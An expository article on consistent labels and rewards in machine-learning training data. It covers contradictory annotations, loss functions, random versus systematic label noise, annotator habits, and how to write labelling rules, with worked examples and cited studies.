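# Consistent Labels and Rewards in Training Data

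## What consistent labels and rewards are, and what a learner does with contradictions

Labels are consistent when cases that are alike in every respect that matters for the task get the same label, no matter who assigns it or when. Machine-learning systems learn from labels, or from rewards, which are scores for something the system did. Two careful annotators (the people, or nowadays models, who assign the labels) might still draw different bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark an object's position and extent, around the same lizard. One includes the tail, while the other leaves it out because the larger box would hold mostly leaves. A detector trained on either convention alone could work well. *Why is data definition hard?*, a set of student notes on a course by the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng, gives a similar example with three ways of boxing iguanas. Any of the three would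 be fine if all the annotators used it, but problems arise when a third of them use each.

The two lizard boxes are contradictory labels, meaning different labels on the same case or on cases that the labelling rule treats as the same. One person can produce them alone. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, done months apart. Each time, the expert cut the text into segments and gave each segment one of seven causal functions. In every myth, the cuts fell in much the same places, but the expert labelled the segments differently. The study covers a single reader on a task with no right answer to check against, so we shouldn't expect the same drift in labels for road signs. The result is still a good reason to keep "whenever" in the definition.

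### How training uses labels and rewards

In supervised learning, the system makes a prediction for each labelled example, and a loss function computes a number that is larger the worse the prediction matches the label. Training adjusts the system's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the examples. The calculation uses only the labels themselves, not the guidelines behind them, the annotators' reasons, or any discussion that settled how to label a difficult case.

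Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. The system acts and receives a reward, and training looks for behaviour with the highest expected total. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard form of this total as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing actions or, with a language model, for producing answers. A *reward model* is a separate model, trained on human or AI judgements, whose scores serve as the reward. A *verifier* is a program or model that checks an output, often against a reference answer or a set of tests, and assigns the reward based on the result.

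### Seven votes for spam, three against

Suppose ten messages are so similar that no intended rule would separate them, but annotators have labelled seven spam and three not spam. What should a filter trained on these messages predict for an eleventh like them?

That depends on the loss. The usual one for classification is cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the model gives all ten messages a probability q of being spam, the average loss is

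−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61. At q = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at q = 0.9 it is 0.76, so a model confident in the majority answer does worse than one that sits on the fence. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, write the same fact as a gradient: for vote shares p and predicted probabilities q, the average gradient at the model's output is q − p, which vanishes when the prediction equals the vote shares. For the ten messages, each spam label pushes the spam score up by 1 − q and each of the others pushes it down by q. At 0.7, seven pushes of 0.3 meet three pushes of 0.7. Both come to 2.1, and the model stays put.

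If all ten labels had agreed, the loss could have fallen towards zero. With these labels, even a bigger network or a longer run can't get it below 0.61, as long as the model can't tell the messages apart. That condition will be important later.

Zero-one loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Answering "spam" every time makes three errors and answering "not spam" makes seven, so the majority label has the lower loss. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, calls this the minimum error rule and illustrates it with abalone, a sea snail. The best guess of a snail's sex from the number of rings on its shell is whichever sex is more common at that number, even where the counts are close. If junking a legitimate message is more than 7/3 times as bad as letting spam through, the best answer for the same ten messages becomes "not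 spam". Many working filters are trained on cross-entropy to get the 0.7 and then apply a threshold to get a decision.

When the labels are numbers, how a learner resolves a split depends on the loss function. Suppose ten annotators grade one essay, and seven give it 8 while three give it 2. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 6.2, a grade that nobody gave. Absolute error is lowest at the median, 8. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general result and adds that any median minimizes absolute error, so with five 8s and five 2s every grade from 2 to 8 is equally good. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset price, the best forecast under absolute error is 0.455 times the best forecast under squared error, with the same information available to both. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*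 (2017) gives an example in which the target is x four times in five and −x otherwise. Squared error gives 0.6x, which is never the right answer, and zero-one loss gives x. The edges of a lizard box are numbers too, so a detector trained on both habits can end up with an edge partway down the tail.

A learner handles contradictory rewards in the same way. Reward models commonly learn from pairs of answers, on the assumption that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. Liu and colleagues give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which passes that difference through a logistic curve. If seven annotators in ten prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If a verifier passes the same answer seven times in ten, its average reward is 0.7, and a policy trained to maximise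 expected reward will learn to prefer any answer that averages 0.8.

In all of these cases the learner ends up with a summary of the votes. Suppose the ten messages were unsolicited newsletters, which one annotator counted as spam while the other counted only fraud. The probability of spam should be 1 under the first annotator's rule and 0 under the second's. The learner's value of 0.7 matches neither rule, and it would have been 0.4 if the first annotator had happened to get four of the messages instead of seven. The learner cannot determine which rule was intended.

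An average of conflicting labels is sometimes the right target. If three people in ten see a dog in a photograph because it is blurred, 0.7 for "cat" is a reasonable answer. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh assume that disagreement reflects this kind of ambiguity in CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by many people. Networks trained on the full vote shares were right slightly more often than networks trained on the majority label (86.9% against 85.7%), and their probabilities were much better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.019 against 0.070.

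The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguish errors, where an annotation departs from the stated guidelines, from ambiguity, where the instructions left the choice open and several annotations would be correct. Either can produce a 7:3 split among annotators, so somebody has to look at the cases to tell which it is.

### Whether training settles, and on what

"Did it converge?" runs together three questions that are better kept apart:

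- Does training settle, in the sense that the loss stops falling and the system stops changing much?
- What does it settle on?
- Is that a sound solution, meaning a system that follows the intended rule on new cases, and not an average of rules, a stock of memorised exceptions or a trick that earns reward?

Contradictions seldom prevent training from settling, but they change what it settles on, and so whether the result is sound. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in a set of photographs from ten categories with a random one, so that one cat might be labeled a truck and the next a frog. They then trained standard image networks without changing the training settings. An Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on its training photographs, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant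 factor. On new photographs, it scored 9.78%, which is chance, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels. Its training accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. There were exceptions, such as AlexNet, an older network that failed to converge on random labels once the experimenters added a penalty on large parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the contrast between random and true labels as part of a puzzle about why a perfect fit to the training data is so often harmless.

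The network could memorise the labels on Zhang and colleagues' photographs because the photographs differed from one another. The same is true of the ten messages if they can be told apart. If they differ in a greeting or a timestamp, a large enough network can learn the seven as spam and the three as exceptions, and the loss falls well below 0.61. The network then labels the eleventh message by its greeting or timestamp. A low training loss is no evidence that the labels agree. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew one label at random from the votes for each photograph, either afresh on every pass through the data or keeping the same draw for many passes. The longer they kept a draw, the worse the network predicted the vote shares on photographs it had not trained on, as would happen if it were memorising the draw. The loss rose from 0.50 with fresh draws to 0.55, 0.61 and 0.67 when they kept labels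 for 5, 10 and 50 passes.

Inconsistent labels can make a good test score misleading. In his letter *Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng imagines transcribers who write the same hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time. Two of them picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A model that always writes "um" agrees with them 70% of the time, so it outscores people even though it recognizes speech no better than they do.

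More data can help, within limits. Ng's other example in the letter is a scratch on a product, which counts as a defect above some length. He puts the learner's error with m examples on the order of 1/√m when annotators use different cut-off lengths, and 1/m when they agree on one. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times the data if they disagree and ten times if they agree. This is optimistic, because averaging many annotators' cut-offs works only if the average matches the intended length.

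### Consistent labels can be wrong

In *The Data-centric AI Approach*, Ng describes the ideal as a deterministic function from inputs to labels, with every label consistent with it. This is a fair definition of consistency, but correctness also depends on whether the function is the one people wanted. Ng gives a convenient test case in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, where annotators labeling scratches agree on a cut-off of 1.5 mm.

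| Labels | Example | What a learner tends to settle on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | Everyone uses 1.5 mm, and 1.5 mm is the length at which the factory wants to reject | The intended cut-off, given enough examples |
| Consistent and wrong | Everyone uses 1.5 mm, but the factory needs to reject at 1 mm | The wrong cut-off, learned cleanly |
| Inconsistent, though each label is correct taken alone | "Um" from some transcribers and "erm" from others | The commoner spelling, or a probability split between the two |
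| Inconsistent and wrong | Some use 1.5 mm and some 3 mm, but the factory needs 1 mm | A blurred cut-off between 1.5 and 3 mm |

Two different labels for the same case can both be correct only if the intended rule allows more than one answer, as it does in the "um" and "erm" row.

Consistently wrong labels are the ones to worry about, because annotators who share a mistake agree perfectly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether a learner resists a falsehood when the truth is also in the data. He trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave that solution and all the wrong ones his generator could have written. A model that copied the frequencies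 in its data would score 50%. When the wrong solutions contained unpredictable errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. When all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule, it scored 48.8%, and models of up to 3 billion parameters also stayed at about 50%. With the false rule in 60% of the data, the smaller models preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

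The result is limited because it comes from one author's experiments with synthetic mathematics, on models far smaller than commercial ones. The models also favored the truth over one false rule of a different construction (55.6%), for reasons he could not establish. But the main finding is what we would expect from the arithmetic of the ten messages, since a false rule that everyone applies the same way affects the loss just as a true one does.

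### Which cases count as alike

Whether two examples are "alike in every respect that matters" depends on the task's rule, and looking or sounding similar is a poor substitute for that rule. *Theia* (2026), a project that generated captions for Incidents1M, a collection of photographs of accidents and disasters, found nearly identical pictures of small contained fires, such as braziers and campfires, that annotators had given opposite "on fire" labels. These labels do seem contradictory, because both fires are contained and any sensible rule would treat them the same. The rule "any visible flame" makes both positive, and "a fire that someone needs to put out" makes both negative. Under the second rule, though, a brazier and a burning litter bin could look just as similar in a photograph and rightly get different labels.

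Surface similarity is an even less reliable guide to labels in text. A spam rule should separate two messages that differ by only one letter in a web address if one address leads to a bank and the other to an impostor. It should also give the same label to two messages that share hardly any words but are the same fraud. Similarly, a verifier should give "1/2" and "0.5" the same reward, but not 12 and 13, even though they are close. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) therefore bases the reward for a correct answer on whether the output is mathematically equivalent to the reference, not on whether the text matches it exactly.

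Sometimes the training data leaves out the information that an annotator used to choose a label. An annotator who can see a sender's history may correctly give different labels to two messages with identical text. If the training data holds only the text, those labels contradict each other, and the filter will settle on the proportion between them, as it did with the newsletters.

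## Predicting the effect of random and systematic labelling errors

Two training sets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different systems, mostly depending on whether a learner can predict the errors. A labelling error is random if, once you know the correct answer, nothing else about the input helps you guess whether the label will be wrong. For example, an annotator might occasionally hit the wrong key. An error is systematic if it depends on some other feature of the input, as when an annotator marks every message in capitals as spam. A learner can pick up this kind of pattern.

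Researchers call both kinds of error label noise and usually divide it into three types rather than two (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*). Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability. In class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the correct class, and in instance-dependent noise it can also depend on the individual example. Only instance-dependent noise is systematic in the sense used here.

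### Random flips between two classes

Suppose a spam filter has a true error rate R, and somebody flips each label in the test set with probability e, whatever the message. The filter will appear to be wrong in two situations. Either it is wrong and the label is intact, which happens with probability R(1 − e), or it is right and the label is flipped, with probability (1 − R)e. Adding the two gives

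measured error = R(1 − e) + (1 − R)e = (1 − 2e)R + e.

With e = 0.2, a filter with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 23%, and one with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%, so the better filter still scores better. As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive and every pair of classifiers keeps its order, so the best classifier on the flipped labels is also the best on the correct ones. When e is one half, every classifier has a measured error of 50%. Above one half, the order reverses and training favours the worst classifier. The same holds for a filter trained on cross-entropy. When e = 0.2, its ideal probability for a message that is definitely spam falls from 1 to 0.8 but stays above 0.5.

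Randomly flipping a fraction e = 0.2 of the labels shrinks a gap of five points to three, while the chance variation in a sample stays about the same. The number of examples needed to see the gap therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². That is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

Symmetric noise does even less harm when there are more classes, because the flipped labels are spread among them. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem change to a random other class, 20% of the examples in each class still have the correct label, and only about 9% have any given wrong one. Class-conditional noise can do more harm because it concentrates the errors in particular classes. If annotators enter "truck" for 60% of vans, the most common label for a van is "truck", and a model trained on more of this data will predict "truck" for vans more consistently.

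### Does error fall more slowly when labels are inconsistent?

Ng claimed in *Data-Centric AI Development* that error falls as 1/m with m consistently labelled examples, but only as 1/√m when annotators use different cut-offs for a scratch. If everyone uses one cut-off, it must lie between the longest scratch marked "OK" and the shortest marked "defect". With m scratches of evenly spread lengths, the gap between those two is on the order of 1/m, which is consistent with the first rate.

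The second half is true of some inconsistencies and false of others. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, studied a learner that picks, from a fixed class of rules, the one with the fewest errors on n examples. Two quantities determine how fast it improves:

- V, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For a single cut-off it is 1.
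- h, the margin, is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the probability of one label and the probability of the other. With random flips at rate e, h is 1 − 2e.

If h is larger than √(V/n), the learner's measured error exceeds the best possible by at most the order of V/(nh), apart from a logarithmic factor. If h is smaller, the bound is √(V/n). Random flips therefore change only the constant and preserve the fast rate, as long as the flip rate is not close to one half. By the formula above, dividing the first bound by 1 − 2e gives a bound on the true error of order V/(n(1 − 2e)²), with the same inverse square as before.

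The slow rate appears when the labels for some inputs are split almost evenly, which happens when annotators use different cut-offs. The scratches on Ng's slides run from 2 to 5 mm. If the annotators' cut-offs spread over that range, the share of "defect" labels rises from 0 to 1 as scratches get longer and passes through one half at the median cut-off, where the margin is zero. Ng's example therefore fits his claim, although the claim doesn't hold for inconsistent labels in general.

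Even 1/√m may be optimistic for those scratches. If the share climbs in a straight line, a cut-off misplaced by a distance d adds measured error in proportion to d², so a small misplacement barely raises that error. Massart and Nédélec cite rates from the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov that put the extra measured error in such a case near n^(−2/3). The distance d then shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so cutting d to a tenth takes a thousand times the data. A learner that fits a smooth curve to the shares can reach 1/√m, but only if the curve has the right shape.

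These bounds also assume that the best rule is in the class the learner searches, which *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008) calls a strong assumption. They are also of little use for a large neural network, where V can exceed the number of examples. In practice, they still help in deciding what to fix first. An hour spent settling the borderline lengths should help more than an hour spent looking for slips on obvious cases.

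### The cyclist by day and by night

Two annotators are labelling photographs for a pedestrian classifier, and each photograph shows one road user. The first annotator counts cyclists as pedestrians, while the second follows the intended rule, which excludes them. They agree about everything else. Of 1,000 test photographs, 200 show cyclists, 100 by day and 100 by night.

If the photographs go to the annotators at random, about half the cyclists get the label "pedestrian", and nothing in the picture indicates which half. The best probability the model can give either label for a cyclist is 0.5. Whatever it answers, it will match only about 100 of the 200 cyclist labels, so its test score can't get much above 90%. Anyone who looks through its errors will see that they are all cyclists and can guess the cause.

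If the first annotator instead labels all the day photographs and the second all the night ones, the number of wrong labels is still 100. But the labels now follow a rule that a model can learn perfectly, in which cyclists are labelled as pedestrians in daylight and as cyclists after dark. A model that learns this rule scores 100% on a test set labelled in the same way, but 90% against the intended rule, because it gets every daytime cyclist wrong. If the annotators swap shifts for the test set, the model scores 80% against their labels.

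So the test score is higher for the arrangement that hides the problem. Adding more photographs won't help either, since their labels will also depend on the lighting. Few projects would deliberately divide work by daylight, but many divide it by camera, site, language or week, and any of these can affect the input in ways a model can detect.

### Patterned disagreement raises the score

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated a labelling project because real projects have no correct labels to compare with. They generated 3,000 samples, each with one five-valued feature and one correct label out of five possible labels, and then corrupted the labels as a careless annotator might. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted samples and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. They repeated this for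 200 levels of corruption and eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. The formula for random flips predicts this, since a test set with errors marks some right answers wrong. When the annotators instead overused the rarest label, the network scored higher against the corrupted labels. At low levels of agreement, it had learned to overuse the same label, which raised its score on the corrupted test set.

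The level of agreement at which scores became inflated depended on how strongly the feature predicted the label. Reidsma and Carletta measured agreement with κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With a very strong link, scores were inflated only below a κ of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong link, inflation began at values that people in the field considered tolerable (0.67 to 0.8). With a weak link, it could begin above 0.8, because the network has little else to learn from.

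They also suggested checking for patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels are associated with the other's. An association is a warning that the errors may be systematic, but the lack of one proves little in a small sample. The check doesn't work with only two labels, because the annotators then have opposite labels on every disputed item, which makes the association perfect whatever the cause.

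### Annotators' habits as patterns

Real annotators also leave detectable patterns in the data they produce. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three English-language datasets of examples written by crowdworkers. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model then close to the state of the art, in three experiments.

The researchers first added the annotator's identifier to each input. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. They then trained BERT to identify which annotator wrote an example. On CommonsenseQA, it recognised the five annotators who wrote the most examples with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum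 of 1) between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, which had 380 annotators, the scores stayed below 0.5.

In their third experiment, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by certain annotators. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points for each of five groups of held-out annotators. On the other two datasets, it fell for some groups and rose for others. To check whether the held-out annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of the examples by each of the most productive annotators into training. Accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so a large part of the problem was that the model had not trained on those annotators' examples.

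These annotators wrote whole sentences, so the model could recognise their styles. Someone who only clicks "spam" or "not spam" leaves no style, so a model can exploit that person's habits only if the input reveals who labelled it, as lighting did for the cyclists. Geva and colleagues propose keeping each annotator's work out of either the training set or the test set. This would expose a habit peculiar to one annotator in both situations, but not a habit that all the annotators share.

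### Eleven consultants, eleven models

When every annotator labels the same cases, the way cases are divided among annotators can't create a pattern, but the choice of annotator still matters. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six variables such as heart rate and drug doses. The researchers trained one model per consultant and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another dataset. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there.

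Agreement between the models' predictions was low, with an average pairwise κ of 0.255 and a range of −0.01 to 0.48. It was lower for patients who were later discharged alive (0.21) than for those who died (0.28).

A model can learn a consultant's grading habits from the labels. Consultant 2 gave grade E to 10.0% of the records and the middle grade, C, to 3.3%, while consultant 8 gave E to 1.7% and C to 36.7%. On the new patients, the model trained on consultant 2's labels gave E to 11.2% and C to 1.4%, and the model trained on consultant 8's gave E to 1.5% and C to 12.5%. Both sets of labels were among the easiest for a model to reproduce, so neither consultant was careless. They were applying different rules, and a hospital that had hired only one of them would have seen no sign of the difference.

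A majority vote didn't solve this. A model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants reached an F1 score of 0.254 on the new patients. When the vote included only consultants whose own labels a model could reproduce well (F1 above 0.7), the score was 0.438. Dropping the least predictable annotators seems to help, but a consultant with a simple, wrong rule would easily pass that filter. Some of the disagreement between models may also come from training on only 60 records. The scores also depend on counting grade A as a prediction of discharge and grade E as a prediction of death, although the consultants were grading severity, not predicting outcomes.

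### What large networks do with wrong labels

The argument that random errors cancel out holds only if the learner can't single out the mislabelled examples, and a large network often can. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks have this capacity by training image networks to fit entirely random labels. Later work examined when networks use it.

Neural networks usually learn the common pattern before they fit the wrong labels. Suppose 90 of 100 similar cat photographs are labelled "cat" and ten are labelled "truck". Early in training, whatever the network learns from one photograph applies to nearly all of them, so the 90 outweigh the ten. Once the network gives the 90 a high probability of "cat", their gradients shrink towards zero. The ten wrong labels then produce most of the remaining gradient, and the network starts to fit them one at a time, using their backgrounds or other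 distinguishing details.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on faulty labels to mark names in text. Training went through phases of fitting, settling and then memorisation. Stopping before the last phase is a common defence. Another is to train only a small number of added parameters, which leaves less room for memorising. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that training only added parameters was generally more robust than full fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of the labels were wrong.

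Neither defence does much against systematic errors. A false rule that covers many examples produces many gradients in the same direction, and the network learns it early, along with the true patterns.

Memorisation can also help find wrong labels, because the examples that a network fits last are suspect. This method is less reliable on mistakes made by people. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) scores each example by how much it contributes to a statistical sign of memorisation, and tests the score on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs with labels from several annotators, including their mistakes. Most of the highest-scoring photographs were wrongly labelled. But over the whole set, a wrongly labelled photograph scored higher than a correctly labelled one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

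### Human errors compared with synthetic ones

Experimenters often flip labels at random because it lets them set the error rate. People's mistakes are concentrated in difficult cases, and evidence is mixed on whether experiments with random flips accurately predict the effects of those mistakes.

*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared simulated errors with real ones made by experts, crowdworkers and language models in the task of marking names in text, and found the real errors much harder to handle. *LARP* (2025), a study of how to filter training data before anyone has chosen a model, repeated its image experiments with crowdworkers' labels, 17.23% of which were wrong, and got results similar to those with uniform flips. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) argues that real errors can do less damage than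 random flips. Real errors tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, where fitting a wrong label shifts the boundary only slightly, while a random flip can give the label "truck" to an image far inside the cat class.

These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. An error near the boundary may do a model little harm and still be very hard to detect, because it looks like a reasonable answer. A cleaning method that does well on random flips may find few such errors. Islam and colleagues give this reading some support. They blurred, fogged or otherwise degraded images and had a pool of models label them, so that a handwritten 4 with thickened strokes might be called a 9. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these labels in ways that they didn't when unreliable raters made errors at similar rates.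 The labellers in both cases were models, so this shows that the structure of the errors matters, but it is only indirect evidence that human errors have that structure.

In the fine-tuning of language models, much of the recent work uses injected errors or another model's mistakes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped the labels of customer reviews from positive to negative and back:

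| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

At 20% label noise, the models lose little accuracy. At 40%, the best classifier is still the same in theory, but finding it takes about 25 times as much data, and Qwen2's accuracy falls most of the way to chance. Llama-2's accuracy rises before it falls, so no single figure here deserves much weight. All three models are also old by now.

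Repeated labelling errors do more harm than scattered ones. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments with questions about invented entities, which could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. As the share of wrong answers in the fine-tuning data grew, accuracy fell faster when those answers were concentrated on a few alternatives than when they were dispersed. The models also became more confident in their mistakes. Krestnikov's small models similarly resisted scattered errors but not errors that followed one false rule.

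Labels written by a language model tend to have this concentrated kind of error. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that the errors in such labels concentrate in a few plausible classes, which makes them harder to handle than uniform noise. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), the loss of accuracy depended on the task. It was negligible on film reviews, but on a product-classification task with many classes, accuracy was 66.05% with labels from a model with 3 billion parameters and 96.26% with correct labels. Accuracy also levelled off early when the researchers added data, as we'd expect if the classifiers were learning the labelling model's systematic errors along with the task.

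*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) handled different types of labelling error separately during training. This raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points and worked better than treating all errors alike. The mix of error types varied between labelling models, so measuring it required a small set of clean labels.

These results make it hard to defend a single tolerable percentage of wrong labels. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a small model fine-tuned on data with 25% completely flawed reasoning did as well as one trained on human-written solutions, but scored five points lower than one trained on another model's correct solutions. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) gives contradictory thresholds for GPT-4o. Its abstract reports that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance, but its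 results section describes the effect of the same share as insignificant. For automatic rewards, the type of error matters at least as much as the rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), random grading errors mainly delayed learning, while predictable rewards for wrong answers could stall it or make it collapse.

### From type of error to symptom

| Type of error | Expected effect | Visible symptom |
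|---|---|---|
| Random flips between two classes, at a rate e below one half | Same best classifier, but roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times the data to find it | Test score capped near 1 − e, with true accuracy higher than measured |
| Random flips, with a large network and long training | Memorised exceptions | Training accuracy near 100% while accuracy on new cases peaks and then falls |
| Different cut-offs on a scale | Slow progress towards a middle cut-off that nobody may have intended | Errors and disagreements cluster around the boundary |
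| Different rules, with cases allotted at random | A probability between the rules | Low scores and middling probabilities on one kind of case, such as cyclists |
| Different rules, with cases allotted by a visible feature | The feature decides the answer | High test score that drops when annotators swap cases |
| One annotator's habit, with that annotator in both training and test sets | The habit, learned as part of the task | Score drops on cases from new annotators |
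| Plausible confusions by a labelling model | The same confusions in the trained system | Accuracy against trusted labels levels off as data grow |
| A mistake that all annotators share | The mistake, learned cleanly | None in the scores or in the agreement between annotators; it shows only against an outside standard |

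## Writing a labelling rule that different people apply alike

Annotators often follow different rules because nobody wrote down the intended rule, or because the written rule doesn't cover the cases they are labelling. Ng's slides describe fixing this by repeatedly finding examples whose labels are ambiguous or inconsistent, deciding how to label them, and adding the decisions to the instructions.

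### The scratched pills

The slides show eight scratched pills, three labelled "OK" and five labelled "defect". The scratches are between about 2 and 5 mm long, and the two labels are mixed along that range. After the correction, the four pills with the shortest scratches are OK and the other four are defects, so a single cut-off accounts for all eight. Suppose the cut-off is 3.5 mm. A team could get from the mixed labels to the consistent ones as follows:

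1. State what the label will be used for. If a machine will throw away every pill marked "defect", the word has to mean "not fit to sell". An annotator who marks every visible scratch is answering a different question.
2. Define each class so that every pill belongs to exactly one. A defect is a pill with a scratch of 3.5 mm or longer, and every other pill is OK.
3. List borderline cases, with a decision for each. A scratch of exactly 3.5 mm is a defect, a curved scratch counts at its full length along the curve, and two scratches of 2 mm don't add up to one of 4 mm.
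4. Pilot the rule. Several annotators label the same pills without conferring. Many of the pills should have scratches close to 3.5 mm, because people will agree about the obvious ones under almost any rule.
5. Discuss the disagreements, and ask for each annotator's reasons before announcing an answer. One of them may have misread the scale, while another wasn't sure whether a long, thin chip is a scratch.
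6. Revise the rule wherever those reasons reveal a gap. The misread scale needs no new rule, but the chip does.
7. Give the new rule a version number, and store the number with every label made under it.
8. Relabel whatever the revision affects. If the cut-off drops to 3 mm, only pills with scratches between 3 and 3.5 mm change. If chips now count as scratches, someone has to look again at every chipped pill marked OK.

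The team then goes back to the pilot with fresh pills, since annotators will remember the ones they argued about.

A stated threshold doesn't remove all disagreement. If annotators can read a length to within 0.2 mm, they may still differ on scratches between 3.3 and 3.7 mm, but that band is only 0.4 mm wide, compared with 3 mm without the threshold.

The cut-off should come from the people who know what the factory can sell, because the annotators' average cut-off only reflects their habits. For other decisions, any answer will do as long as everyone uses it. Ng's letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* mentions transcribers who write the same hesitation as "um, yes please" or "um … yes please", and here the rule can simply pick the comma.

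Kahn (2022), in *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'*, reports that Ng also recommends leaving unclear examples out of the training set. This makes sense for a photograph too blurred to measure. It is riskier for a sharp photograph of a pill with a 3.5 mm scratch, because the factory will keep producing such pills and the trained system will have to sort them.

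Annotators could also record the length in millimetres and let a program apply the cut-off. Changing the cut-off from 3.5 to 3 mm would then require no relabelling.

### One rule for everyone, or each annotator's own view

People sincerely disagree about some labels, such as whether a post is hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that anyone commissioning such labels should choose between two approaches. In prescriptive labelling, all annotators apply one written rule, whatever they believe. In descriptive labelling, each annotator gives their own view, so the dataset works like a survey.

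The intended use determines whether labels should be prescriptive or descriptive. A company that trains a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ between groups needs descriptive ones. If the instructions leave the choice open, some annotators will apply a rule and others will give their opinions, and the resulting labels won't be useful for either purpose.

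Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

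The third group is the most useful for someone writing instructions. Its annotators had a definition and knew they were supposed to apply criteria, yet they agreed no better than people giving their personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. A one-paragraph definition leaves the difficult cases to the annotators' own judgement, though its author may think of it as a rule.

Detailed guidelines don't always produce this much agreement. *ValueScope* (2024), a study of social norms on Reddit, trained its annotators and repeatedly revised its guidelines, but κ was only 0.56. The 0.78 shows only that people could apply the guidelines alike, not that the guidelines described hate speech well.

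If annotators disagree on a prescriptive label, someone has made a mistake or the rule has a gap, and either should be fixed. Disagreement on a descriptive label may reflect a real difference of opinion or a slip, and an agreement score doesn't show which.

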